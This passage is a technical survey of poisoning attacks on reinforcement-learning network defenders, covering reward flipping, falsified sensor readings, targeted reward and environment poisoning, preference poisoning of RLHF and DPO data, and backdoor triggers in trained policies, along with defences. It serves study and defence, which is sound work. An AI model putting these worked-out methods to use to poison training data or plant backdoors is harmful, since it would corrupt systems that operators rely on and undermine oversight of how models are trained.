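Among the experiences in each training batch whose error and reward have opposite signs, the attacker picks the one with the largest error and flips its reward. Han and colleagues skip experiences where the signs match, reasoning that a flip would lower the loss. That is true only if the error is larger than the reward. With a reward of 0.6 and an error of 0.3, a flip still raises the loss from 0.09 to 0.81, so their attack does less damage than it could.

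The attacker could flip between one and five rewards in each round of training, up to 5 per cent of all the defender's experiences. The loss went up and training slowed, sometimes considerably, but the defender still learned the optimal actions.

A high loss means the defender's predictions are wrong, but wrong predictions can still rank the actions correctly. If the flips were spread evenly across all experiences, a 5 per cent rate would turn an average reward of r into 0.95r − 0.05r, or 0.9r, and the best action would still be the best. The attack does not spread its flips evenly, so this only roughly explains why it failed. Altered rewards can change a policy under other conditions. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on wireless network control, describes an attacker who flips or shrinks rewards only when the learner is doing well, so that the learner comes to treat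 good actions as harmful.

A delay matters less in a simulator, where the operator can train for longer, than on a live network, where the defender would make poor decisions in the meantime. But the attacker in this experiment can read the training batches and calculate the model's errors, and someone with that much access could probably do more harm in other ways than by flipping one reward in twenty.

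### Two false readings at every step

The second attack falsifies the defender's observations without changing the reward formula. At each step, the attacker reports one compromised node as clean (a false negative) and one clean node as compromised (a false positive).

The attacker first finds the action the defender currently rates highest in the true state. For each node in turn, it changes the reading, checks how far that action's rating falls, and restores the reading. It then keeps the false negative and the false positive that lowered the rating most. With three nodes compromised and 29 clean, this takes 32 checks, whereas testing every such pair would take 87.

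Suppose the defender's best action is to isolate node 3.6, which it rates at 0.8. Falsely reporting 3.6 as clean lowers that rating to 0.3, a bigger drop than hiding either of the other compromised nodes would cause. A false alarm on node 3.5 lowers it further. To the defender, 3.6 now looks clean and 3.5 looks infected, so it may well isolate 3.5 while the intruder keeps spreading from 3.6.

The false readings also corrupt what the defender learns. The value it assigns to its previous action depends partly on the value of the state that followed, which the attacker has made look worse than it was. The defender also gets less training in taking the right action in the true state. The reward can change too, presumably because it depends on how many nodes appear compromised.

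When the attacker could falsify readings from any node, the average number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. Han and colleagues repeated each set of experiments 15 to 25 times.

These results look far worse than those of the reward attack, but the reward attacker altered at most 5 per cent of experiences. The attacker who falsified sensor readings altered all of them, though only two of the 80 bits each time. The experiments therefore don't establish that false readings are more dangerous than false rewards at the same poisoning rate.

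Han and colleagues also don't specify whether the false readings continued while they counted the preserved nodes. If the readings did continue, some of the damage came from evasion rather than poisoning.

### Which nodes the attacker controls

An attacker who falsifies only two nodes per step may still need access to most of the network, because the best two keep changing. Han and colleagues therefore counted how often the unlimited attack chose each node and restricted a second attacker to the most frequent choices, with two nodes to report as compromised and two to report as clean. For DDQN, they replaced one of the top two false positives because both were directly connected to the critical server, and they thought an attacker was unlikely to control both.

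| | DDQN | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes isolated by the unpoisoned policy | 3.6, 1.3, 2.2, 2.1 | 1.5, 3.3, 2.2, 2.1 |
| Compromised nodes the attacker could report as clean | 2.7, 3.6 | 2.7, 1.5 |
| Clean nodes the attacker could report as compromised | 3.5, 4.1 | 1.3, 3.5 |

The attack became clearly weaker, mostly because of the limit on false negatives, but the defender still preserved fewer than half as many nodes as it did without poisoning.

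The intruder holds all the nodes in the second row from the start. For each learner, they include a node that the unpoisoned policy isolates, and for DDQN it is the first node isolated. The attacker therefore benefits most from making the nodes it already holds look clean, which is also the easiest deception to arrange if a machine reports on its own health. False alarms on other machines are harder to arrange, because the intruder would have to provoke the detector into flagging them or tamper with the reports on their way to the controller.

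In another variant, the attacker knows the sequence of actions that the fully trained defender would take and tries to prevent those actions. This did more damage, especially to DDQN. Pushing the defender towards a chosen wrong action worked less well, so the attack is less useful to someone who wants the defender to do something specific, such as isolate a rival's server.

### Practising on a surrogate

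In the attacks so far, the attacker had access to the defender's model. In the black-box version, the attacker trains a surrogate defender and uses it to choose the false readings. Han and colleagues tried surrogates with a different number of layers from the victim, and surrogates that used a different learning algorithm (DDQN against an A3C victim, and A3C against a DDQN victim). Attacks using either kind of surrogate were only slightly less effective than attacks with direct access, so an operator gains little by keeping the choice of algorithm secret.

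The surrogates had two advantages that a real intruder might lack. They trained on the complete layout of the network, and Han and colleagues had used the white-box attack to choose the nodes in the table, the only ones the attacker could falsify. This restriction was meant as a handicap, but it also limited the attacker to effective targets. An intruder who controlled four other machines might do much less damage.

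Han and colleagues also restricted the attack to the first three steps of each training episode, which made it weaker in every case they tried but still effective. The unpoisoned DDQN policy contains the intruder with four isolations, so an attack on the first three steps still covers most of those decisions. Poisoning three later steps instead might achieve much less, but Han and colleagues did not test that.

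Han and colleagues tried one countermeasure. When the defender chose an action deliberately, not as a random experiment, and received a positive reward, the training program raised that reward by 5 per cent, up to a maximum of 1, so 0.6 became 0.63. They reasoned that early in an attack the defender's preferred action is probably still the right one, and a small bonus offsets the attacker's effort to make it look bad. This made DDQN much less vulnerable to the white-box attack with limited nodes. Without an attack, a 5 per cent error in the rewards could slow the defender's learning but did not stop it from learning the optimal actions. They called these results preliminary.

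### An attacker who sees part of the network

Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, reported that the countermeasure worked poorly on a larger network of 100 nodes and 172 links. They also dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the whole layout. The attacker sees 34 nodes and 46 links in one set-up, and 51 nodes and 80 links in the other. It can spread only along links it knows about, while the defender still sees everything.

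They published the reward formula for this version. A step scores −1 if the intruder takes a critical server or the defender's action is invalid. Otherwise it scores:

r = 1 − α × (U / N) × βᵗ − C × c × βᵗ − m

U is the number of nodes that cannot reach the server, N is the total number of nodes, C is the number of nodes that the intruder took in that step, and c is the penalty for each. The migration cost m applies only if the defender moves the server. The constants α and β are at least 1, and t is the step number. If β is above 1, the same damage lowers the score more at later steps, which encourages the defender to contain the intruder quickly. For example, with α = 1, β = 1.1 and c = 0.1, a defender that has eight nodes cut off and loses one more scores 0.80 at step 1 and 0.71 at step 5.

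Without poisoning, the best policies preserved 92 nodes with four isolations in the first set-up, and 82 nodes with five isolations in the second. The second intruder is harder to contain because it knows more routes.

In preliminary experiments, Han and colleagues compared four attacks: flipping about 5 per cent of the rewards, changing readings at random, choosing readings to minimise the defender's rewards, and choosing readings to make the best action less likely. The last attack worked best, so they used it for the main tests. The attacker trained a DDQN surrogate on the part of the network it could see, then used the surrogate to attack both a DDQN and an A3C defender. At each step, the attacker could falsify one or two readings from clean nodes and the same number from compromised nodes, chosen from a list of four, six or eight clean nodes and two compromised ones. Adding more compromised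 nodes to the list made no obvious difference.

The attack worked against both learners. In many runs the intruder took the critical server, and in others the defender saved fewer nodes than it could have. The attacker who saw 51 nodes generally did more damage than the one who saw 34. Han and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate, which resembles the victim more closely when it trains on more of the network. That is plausible, but the attacker who saw 51 nodes also had more routes to the server, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

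Longer lists of nodes helped the attacker by giving it better choices and letting it poison more steps in each episode. Because of the second effect, falsifying one reading of each kind per step did more harm than falsifying two when the list had six clean nodes. If a false alarm uses up a node, for instance because the defender isolates it, six nodes last six steps at one per step but only three at two per step. An attacker with few machines may therefore do more harm by spreading out its false readings.

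### Reversing the false readings

For this larger network, Han and colleagues designed an *inversion defence*, which applies the attack in reverse. The attacker picks the readings that make the best action look as bad as possible. When the defender receives a state that may be false, it looks for the changes that would make its preferred action look as good as possible, and treats the changed readings as the true ones. It can then train on the corrected experience alone or together with the experience it received.

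The defender does not know which nodes the attacker can falsify, so it has to check all 100, and it has to guess how many readings are false. The attacker starts from the best action in the true state, but the defender cannot see that state and has to start from the action that looks best in the falsified one. If the attack has already succeeded, the two actions differ, and the correction could strengthen the mistake.

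Han and colleagues tested the method against their strongest attack, in which the attacker sees 51 nodes, has eight clean and two compromised nodes on its list, and falsifies two readings of each kind per step. They had the defender assume one, two or three false readings of each kind, and a wrong guess did not ruin the defence. The share of runs in which the intruder took the critical server fell from almost 100 per cent to under 30 per cent on average.

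When the defender assumed an attack and there was none, it still learned the optimal actions in most runs. For DDQN, the remaining runs preserved only one node fewer. An operator could therefore leave the defence on without knowing whether anyone was attacking, which matters because the method cannot detect an attack.

The main drawback is that, for every experience, the defender has to re-evaluate its preferred action once for each of the 100 nodes, while the attacker only has to check the ten on its list. Han and colleagues report that this slows training significantly, and suggest checking only the nodes whose readings matter most. That would help in a network of thousands of machines, where checking every node would take even longer, but it would also reveal to an attacker which nodes the defender leaves unchecked.

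Losing the critical server in up to three runs out of ten is still a poor result for a security system. The attacker in these tests also did not know about the defence. An attacker who did could choose readings that remain harmful after the defender's correction. Han and colleagues listed such attackers as future work in 2018.

### Clean sensors and a predictable intruder

Both studies represent each node as either compromised or not, so the attacker can change the defender's view by flipping one bit. A defender that used logs, traffic measurements and several security products would be harder to fool this way, because the attacker would have to forge consistent evidence across all of them. Han and colleagues planned to replace the bits with measurements of network performance.

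The sensors were also unusually good. In the 2018 study, they caught 90 per cent of compromises and raised no false alarms until the attacker forged some, so the defender could rely on any alarm before then. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which tested unpoisoned defenders on a different simulated network, suggests how much this matters. A defender called Vejde scored an average of −6,501 with perfect alerts and −62,453 when 1 per cent of readings were wrong at random, while doing nothing scored about −81,000. A version trained with noise scored only slightly better, at −60,355, and a hand-written defender did about as badly. If random errors do this much harm, the unpoisoned defenders in Han and colleagues' experiments would probably have preserved fewer nodes with realistic sensors, and the gap attributed to poisoning might be smaller.

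By contrast, Han and colleagues found random changes to the readings ineffective in their own preliminary tests. The two results do not contradict each other, because the networks, rewards and defenders all differ, but they make it hard to say in general how many false readings a defender can tolerate.

Finally, the intruder follows a fixed script. It has to take every node on the path to the server, so isolating four or five well-chosen nodes is enough to stop it. Real intruders who steal a password can often go straight to the machine they want, and they change tactics when something fails. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write and revise attack plans against defenders that had already finished learning. Against four defenders built for CAGE Challenge 4, its plans worsened their scores by an average of 628 per cent compared with the standard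 scripted intruder, without any poisoning. An intruder that capable might not bother to corrupt the training of a defender it can already beat. It might also find weaknesses in a poisoned policy that a scripted intruder would never exploit, so the number of nodes lost to the script could understate the damage.

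## Manipulated rewards

Han and colleagues flipped rewards to make their defender's predictions as wrong as possible, but the defender still learned the right actions. In targeted reward poisoning, the attacker instead picks a policy for the defender to learn, then looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes this policy the best one.

### Isolate or wait

Suppose a defender sees an alert on one host and can either isolate the host or wait. For simplicity, it cannot reverse either choice. If it isolates the host, it receives a reward of −1 once and 0 at every later step, because the host is then safe. If it waits, it receives 0 now, but the intruder takes over the host and the reward is −1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, isolating has a total value of −1, and waiting has a total value of −0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 − … = −9.

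The attacker wants the defender to wait, but the training program rejects any reward outside the range from −1 to 0. The attacker has to falsify the rewards after the first step, because at that step isolating already has the lowest permitted reward and waiting the highest. If the compromised host reports a reward of r per step, waiting is worth 9r, which beats the −1 for isolating only if r is above −1/9, or about −0.11. The reports have to average above that threshold for as long as the defender keeps learning from them, so a single false report is not enough. The attacker could instead lie about the isolated host, but would have to report a reward below about −0.89 at every step.

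### Editing a stored log

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, turned the attacker's search into an optimisation problem. Their learner trains on a stored log of experience, and the attacker edits the rewards in the log beforehand. Let r⁰ be the original list of rewards, r the altered list, π† the policy that the attacker wants, and ε a small positive margin. The attacker solves:

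minimise ‖r − r⁰‖

subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every action a other than π†(s)

The first line is the size of the change to the rewards, which the attacker can measure as the sum of the absolute alterations, the square root of the sum of their squares, or the largest single one. The second line, in which the Q-values follow from the altered rewards, requires the attacker's chosen action to beat every alternative by at least ε. Without this margin, the chosen action could tie with another and the learner might pick either. The problem is convex, so any solution that is better than all those near it is also the best overall, and standard software can find the smallest change that meets the requirement.

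In the isolate-or-wait example with ε = 0.1, and a log that contains each situation once, the attacker can raise the compromised host's reward from −1 to −0.1. Waiting is then worth −0.9, and no smaller total change would work. A real log contains many records of the same situation, and Ma and colleagues' learner averages them. Suppose a log contains ten ignored alerts, each followed by 100 steps of compromise. Raising all 1,000 later rewards by 0.9 is a total change of 900, while raising the ten immediate rewards from 0 to 8.1 has the same effect with a total change of 81. If nothing limits the rewards, a few very large changes therefore add up to less than many small ones, though they are much easier to spot in a log where no genuine reward is above zero.

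Ma and colleagues proved that an attacker who can change rewards without limit can always teach the learner any policy. In their proof, the attacker gives a reward of (1 − γ)ε for each wanted action and −γε for any other, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the rewards are 0.1 and −0.9. Always obeying then yields a total discounted reward of 1, whereas deviating once and then obeying yields −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0. The learner therefore does best to obey, whatever the rest of its environment is like.

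Some of the reward changes were tiny. To send a simulated vehicle to a different destination, the attack altered a log of 400 rewards by 0.73, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. But the attacker needs the whole log, write access to it, and knowledge of how the learner will use it, and merely breaking into a monitored machine provides none of these.

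### Lying while the defender learns

An attacker who intercepts rewards during training cannot change rewards the learner has already received and does not know exactly what the learner will do next. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies this case with a cap, Δ, on how much the attacker can change any one reward.

A lie of at most Δ at every step can change a Q-value by at most Δ/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of all the lies. The attacker can raise one action by that much and lower another by the same amount, closing a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). If the best action leads by more than this in every state, the attack must fail. The safe limit is therefore:

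Δ₁ = (1 − γ) × (smallest lead of the best action) / 2

In the isolate-or-wait example the lead is 8, so Δ₁ is 0.1 × 8/2 = 0.4. This limit is exact here. If an attacker moves every reward by 0.4 in the most harmful direction, waiting is worth 0.4 + 9 × (−0.6) = −5 and isolating is worth −1.4 + 9 × (−0.4) = −5, so any larger change makes waiting look better. Zhang and colleagues also give a level above which an attack is always possible. In this example it is 7.6, so this level can be far higher than the attacker needs.

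The safe limit applies in the long run to a learner that keeps trying every action in every state and makes smaller and smaller adjustments. A defender can do that in simulation, but nobody would let it repeatedly ignore real intrusions on a live network just to keep testing that action.

Zhang and colleagues then compared attackers who always alter the reward for a given action in the same way with attackers who adapt to the learner's current Q-values. The adaptive attacker reads these values and calculates the reward that will make its chosen action rank highest after the next update. For instance, a defender's Q-value for isolating is −1, and the true reward for waiting would move its Q-value for waiting to −4 at the next update. With a learning rate of one half, only half of any added reward reaches the Q-value, so the attacker adds 6.2 to raise it to −0.9, above the value for isolating.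 The adaptive attacker also uses temporary rewards to steer the learner into the states where it wants to change the learner's choice of action, starting with the most remote.

They tested this on a row of five positions with a goal at the right-hand end, where the attacker wanted the learner to walk left into the wall whenever it reached the left-hand end. Under a fixed attack that changed rewards by up to 0.2, the learner did not have the attacker's desired policy for about 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. An adaptive attack that changed rewards by up to 1 needed about 30 steps, and further optimisation cut that to 13. Part of the difference comes from the larger cap, and with a cap of 0.1 the adaptive attacks did no better than the fixed ones. But when all attacks had a cap of 2, the time that fixed attacks needed grew exponentially as the row lengthened from 3 to 12 positions, while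 the time for adaptive attacks grew roughly in proportion to the row's length.

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, call an attack "stealthy" if it always reports the same false cost for the same action in the same state. They showed that a Q-learner under such an attack still settles on stable values if the false costs are bounded. They also showed that the attacker can never get the policy it wants if the false costs stay within a certain region around the true costs. Reporting costs consistently hides the attack from an auditor who only looks for contradictions between records, but an auditor who can work out the correct cost for a single record will detect the false cost immediately, every time it appears.

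They also distinguish attackers by what they know. An "omniscient" attacker knows the costs and dynamics of the whole environment, a "peer" sees what the learner sees, an "ignorant" attacker sees only past costs, and a "blind" one sees nothing. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacker knows even more than the omniscient one, since it reads the learner's values at every step. An intruder on a company network may know less than a peer.

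Attackers can do considerable damage without this knowledge if they aren't trying to make the learner adopt a particular policy. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment works. They made DQN, PPO and other common learners adopt poor policies in simulated control tasks by corrupting rewards on a small fraction of training steps. Han and colleagues' failure with 5 per cent of rewards therefore doesn't show that corrupting a small share of rewards is harmless.

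### Changing what follows an action

An attacker can also leave every reward correct and change what happens after an action. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) studies an attacker who can alter rewards, transitions between states, or both. It covers learners that plan in a poisoned environment and learners that receive poisoned feedback as they learn, and finds that the attacker can teach any target policy under mild conditions. An earlier version, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), points out that the same mathematics applies to a teacher who designs lessons, which is why the title uses the word "teaching".

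In the isolate-or-wait example, waiting always led to a compromise. If it instead does so with probability p, and the alert is otherwise harmless, waiting is worth −9p, which beats isolating when p is below one in nine. An intruder who can trigger more than eight harmless alerts for every real one can therefore teach the defender to ignore the real ones, if the defender can't tell them apart. The rewards are all genuine, and waiting is the best policy for the training data, but it stops being the best policy when the intruder stops sending harmless alerts.

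### When cheap attacks cannot work

Ma and colleagues' attack assumes that the attacker can choose any reward. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found that what an attacker can achieve depends on whether rewards have limits. Without limits, an attacker can force any policy on any learner that learns about as fast as is theoretically possible, and the total change to the rewards grows no faster than the square root of the training time, T. Training for a hundred times as long then increases that total at most about tenfold, so the average change per step shrinks towards zero.

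When rewards are bounded, changing them is not always enough for an attack to succeed. An attacker who can also replace the learner's actions can again succeed with total tampering of order √T, without knowing anything about the environment. In the isolate-or-wait example, suppose the attacker secretly replaces each "isolate" command with "wait". The intruder then compromises the host either way, so both choices are worth −9. If the attacker also reports a reward of −1 instead of 0 for that first step, isolating appears to be worth −10, and the defender learns that isolation does not help.

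This left open which policies an attacker can teach through rewards alone with little tampering. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) answered this for linear MDPs. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning task, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In a linear MDP, a list of d numbers, φ(s, a), describes each combination of state and action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of those numbers. The reward is φ(s, a)·θ, where θ is a list of weights. Any task small enough to write out as a table is a linear MDP, because each combination can have a number of its own.

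The test looks for altered weights, θ†, that give the largest possible margin ε under three conditions:

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε

φ(s, π†(s))·θ† = φ(s, π†(s))·θ

‖θ†‖ ≤ √d

The conditions apply at each step of an episode, to every state that the target policy reaches and every other action a. They require the altered rewards to make the target policy best, leave the rewards for following that policy unchanged, and not be too large. If the largest margin, ε*, is above zero, an attacker can teach the learner the target policy with an amount of tampering that becomes negligible relative to the number of training episodes. If ε* is zero or negative, no such attack exists, even against a standard learner with no protection.

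The second condition explains why the successful attacks change few rewards. The attacker changes a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy, and a competent learner does so less and less often as it learns to treat that policy as the best.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' theorem covers episodes of fixed length without discounting, but the isolate-or-wait example illustrates its logic. The attacker wants the defender to wait, so it must leave the rewards for waiting unchanged, and the value of waiting stays at −9. If the defender continues to receive rewards after isolating a host, the attacker can report −1 at each of those steps. Isolating is then worth −10, the margin is 1, and the attack requires little falsification. If isolation ends the episode, there are no later rewards to falsify, so the value of isolating cannot fall below −1 and the margin is −8. The attacker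 must then make every compromised step look harmless, which requires extensive falsification.

In larger problems, the features can protect the learner too. If the feature values of a moderate response lie exactly halfway between those of a mild and a drastic one, its Q-value will always lie halfway between theirs. No choice of weights can make it the best of the three, so an attacker cannot force the learner to prefer it.

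Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues evaluated the prediction for deep reinforcement learning on three simulated control tasks, training a neural network to find features that make each task approximately linear. The attacker's targets included making a two-legged robot run backwards and making a car climb the wrong hill. Where the test predicted that an attack would work, the victim learned the attacker's behaviour in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Where it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88 to 93 per cent of cases.

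Those predictions are good, but the attack succeeded in up to 12 per cent of the cases predicted to be robust. Retraining the network on the same task could also change the verdict from robust to vulnerable, so an operator can't rely on certifying a task once. The paper's conclusion claims success in the original environments, but the experiments used the learned approximations, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say elsewhere that there may be no guarantee for the original environments. Each verdict also covers only one target policy, while a network defender has many possible bad policies, and any that leaves one particular server alone may suit an intruder.

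### Where a live defender's reward comes from

These papers measure the effort an attack takes by the total change to the rewards. For an intruder, the effort depends on which reports they can influence, and repeating a false report a million times may take no more effort than sending it once. If a defender learns only in a simulator and then stops learning, the intruder has to reach the simulator. For a defender that keeps learning on a live network, the obvious sources of reward are detectors, service monitors and analysts' verdicts.

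A detector that reports compromised hosts would supply the penalty for waiting. Most intruders want to hide, and the machines they already control are the easiest to disguise as clean. To raise the average reported reward above −0.11, they would have to hide the compromise at about 89 per cent of steps. The theory treats this as a large manipulation, but a competent intruder already does it to avoid being caught. A poor detector can have the same effect without any tampering. If it detects a quiet intruder at only one step in ten, the average reward is −0.1 and the defender learns to wait.

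Service monitors measure whether applications respond and how fast, so they would penalise isolation for disrupting legitimate work. An intruder elsewhere in the network could slow a service down whenever the defender isolates a host, so that isolation seems to do lasting harm. This is difficult without other manipulation, because the harm would have to reach 0.89 per step. It is easier if the intruder also hides some of the compromise. If half of the compromised steps are hidden and the intruder causes harm of 0.4 per step after each isolation, waiting is worth −4.5 and isolating −4.6, which makes waiting the slightly better choice for the defender.

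Analysts are harder to fool than any single monitor, but they are slow and have limited time. Huang and colleagues describe attackers who hide the real attack among many feints, which overload human operators. If tired analysts start closing alerts as false alarms, and the defender is penalized for an unnecessary isolation each time they do, the feints become a form of reward poisoning.

None of this gives the intruder the precise control that Ma and colleagues' attacker has. An intruder who suppresses alerts cannot choose a reward of exactly −0.1, and usually cannot see the defender's Q-values. But the intruder doesn't need that precision to hide on compromised machines, because waiting looks better to the defender the more completely the intruder hides.

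### Rewards learned from human comparisons

Writing a reward formula is difficult, and people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better. A *reward model* turns many such comparisons into scores. In the usual version, the model predicts that people will prefer response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(score of a − score of b)). If analysts prefer isolating a host in 90 of 100 comparisons, the model scores isolation ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher than the alternative. A learner then trains on the scores as if they were rewards.

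An attacker who can flip recorded preferences would have to flip 41 of those 100 to put waiting ahead of isolation. For an unusual kind of alert with only ten comparisons, nine of them in favour of isolation, five flips would be enough. Rare situations therefore take the fewest flips to poison, at least if the model scores each kind of alert separately.

Models that share features between situations are more complicated, because a flipped preference about one alert also affects others. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how to choose the flips in a related method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the policy directly to favour the responses that people preferred. Training follows the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment, until it reaches zero. Yang and colleagues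 proved that, for a simple class of policies, flipping one label changes the gradient by a fixed amount:

±β × (features of the first response − features of the second)

β is a setting of the training method, and the sign depends on the original label. The change does not depend on the policy that the learner currently has, so the attacker can plan every flip before training starts. It calculates the gradient at the policy it wants, g†, and looks for a set of flips whose changes add up to −g†. They cancel the gradient at that policy, and training comes to rest there.

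Since each feature vector has length at most 1, a single flip can change the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and ‖g†‖ = 8, the minimum is 40 flips. The attacker may need many more, or no set of flips may work, because the attacker can only flip comparisons that are already in the data. Deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset.

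Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods, which they tested on artificial data and on a public collection of human preferences. Neither dataset involves network defence. One method worked much better when different label flips produced less similar changes. Yang and colleagues also derive a similar result for simple reward models. The attacker must be able to read the whole dataset and change its labels at will, which a single dishonest or careless analyst could not do.

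### Training that allows for false rewards

The simplest precaution is to reject rewards that look wrong. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* combines clipping, which forces each reward into a permitted range, with a filter that uses the mean and variance of rewards to find anomalies. This kept a wireless network performing well under attack. The method needs little computation and would stop the reward of 8.1 in the stored log, but not a compromised host's report of −0.1, which is well within the range. If the intruder hides 95 per cent of the time, the filter may discard the occasional correct −1 as an outlier.

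Other defences assume that some false rewards will get through. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues cite Banihashem and colleagues, whose work includes *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in the literature on robust training and detection. Robust methods generally choose the policy that does best under the worst true rewards compatible with the recorded ones. This requires an assumption about how far the recorded rewards can be from the true ones, and overestimating or underestimating that gap does harm. For example, if waiting on a healthy host carries no penalty, a defender that allows for a hidden penalty of 0.5 at every step still values waiting at −5. It will isolate the host if it trusts that isolation carries a penalty of only 1. An operator who is too cautious can therefore take healthy hosts offline, as an availability attacker would.

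Another approach is to train in several environments and look for rewards that vary suspiciously between them. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* attributes this approach to Bouhaddi and Adi, and criticizes it for requiring access to multiple environments. A company usually has one network. It could build simulated copies, but rewards from a simulator would not reveal that a monitor on the live network was reporting false data.

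Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action leads by a wide margin, which raises the safe limit on Δ. Multiplying every reward by ten widens the margin, but it also lets an attacker who controls a monitor falsify the reward by ten times as much. Reducing the attacker's share of the reward is more useful. If the reward in the isolate-or-wait example is the average of three monitors, each reporting between −1 and 0, an intruder who controls one of them can move it by at most one third. This is below the safe limit of 0.4, so the defender will eventually learn to isolate. An intruder who controls two can make waiting worth −3 and isolating worth −7. The three monitors therefore have to run on separate machines with separate credentials.

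## Backdoors: policies that fail only when a trigger appears

A backdoored policy behaves well until its trigger appears, then takes an action the attacker chose in advance, such as doing nothing while an intruder crosses the network. An operator who watches the defender for long enough may notice the reward attacks in the previous section, because they constantly affect its behavior, but could miss a backdoor if the trigger doesn't appear during that time.

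### Two aims

Let s be an observation, δ(s) the same observation with the trigger added, and a⁺ the attacker's target action. The attacker wants the policy to choose a⁺ when it receives δ(s) and to perform as well as an unpoisoned policy when it receives s. Researchers measure the first aim by the attack success rate, which is the average probability of a⁺ across triggered observations, and the second by the benign return.

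*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), one of the first papers to plant backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents, adds the condition that the trigger should have little effect on an unpoisoned agent. A trigger that made every agent fail would be an evasion attack, and the attacker would not need to tamper with training.

Ordinary performance tests measure only the benign return, which the attacker tries to preserve. The CAGE Challenge 2 organisers ran each defender for 1,000 episodes per test condition, or 100,000 observations if an episode has 100 steps. If a trigger arises by chance once in ten million observations, such a test has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Even then, the defender would make one bad move in 100,000, and the average score would hardly change.

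### What a trigger could be in a network

In a video game, the trigger can be a patch of pixels that has no effect on play, such as the 3×3 patch that Kiourti and colleagues put in the top left corner of the screen. In a CAGE observation, however, every bit describes a host, so an intruder who cannot tamper with the sensors has to produce the trigger by doing something that the sensors detect.

An intruder could trigger a backdoor without tampering with the defender's sensors. For example, the intruder could scan three particular machines at the same moment, and the sensors would accurately report the pattern that the attacker had used as the trigger during training. A simple pattern will sometimes occur by accident, so the defender will occasionally fail when no attacker is present, and the operator may investigate. A complicated pattern avoids this, but the intruder has to generate more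 detectable activity to produce it while the defender is still working properly.

Researchers have tried triggers of this kind outside computer security. *BAFFLE* (2022) lists several, including a car that speeds up or slows down near the victim, a sequence of legal moves by an opponent in a game, and a pattern spread over several observations. On a network, such a pattern might be a series of failed logins at set intervals. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an attacker can alter only part of what a real robot observes. An intruder who controls two of a network's 13 machines faces the same limit.

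*TooBadRL* (2025) describes a way to choose which input to alter, what value to give it and when to insert the trigger during training. In policies trained with PPO, the resulting backdoors worked more than 97 per cent of the time on four simulated control tasks. An intruder would benefit only if they could influence the chosen input.

### TrojDRL: fixed bonuses

Kiourti and colleagues attacked an actor-critic learner, which belongs to the same family as Han and colleagues' A3C defender. Its critic is a network that estimates the total reward that will follow from a state. After each action, the learner subtracts this estimate from the total reward that followed. The difference is the action's advantage, and actions with a positive advantage become more likely.

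At regular intervals during training, the attacker adds the patch to the observation. In the strong version of the attack, the attacker also overrides the agent's action. Half of the time they force the target action and report a reward of +1, and the other half they force some other action and report −1. The penalties are needed because, if every triggered state gave a reward of +1, the critic would learn to predict +1 there whatever the agent did, and the target action would have no advantage. With equal numbers of +1s and −1s, the critic predicts about 0, so the target action has an advantage of about +1 and the other actions have an advantage of about −1, ignoring later rewards.

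A weaker attacker cannot override the agent's actions and has to wait for it to try the target action. In an untargeted version of the attack, the attacker forces random actions and rewards all of them, so the agent learns to act at random when it sees the trigger.

The targeted attacks needed as few as 20,000 poisoned states out of 80 million, or 0.025 per cent, and the agents then took the target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time. In the game Breakout, an agent poisoned by the strong attack lost a life after 24 steps on average when the trigger was on the screen, while an unpoisoned agent lasted 723. Without the trigger, the poisoned agent did about as well as the unpoisoned one, lasting 660 steps against 613.

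*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) cuts the share of poisoned steps to 0.003 per cent by poisoning only the states with the highest attack value. A state's attack value is Q(s, best action) − Q(s, a⁺), where the Q-values assume optimal play afterwards. For a network defender, doing nothing loses little reward when the network is quiet, but it loses at least the 10-point Impact penalty if it lets an intruder disrupt the operational server. The attacker would therefore concentrate on the steps just before such a disruption. *BadRL* also tailors the trigger to each state, which makes the trigger easier for the agent to learn and remember.

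The attacker needs a simulator of the victim's environment to estimate these values. Another difficulty is that the agent has the strongest incentive to avoid the target action in the states where that action does most harm. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) tested a version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger and found that it succeeded less often than the weaker TrojDRL attack in all six environments. In Highway Merge, a driving task, it succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time.

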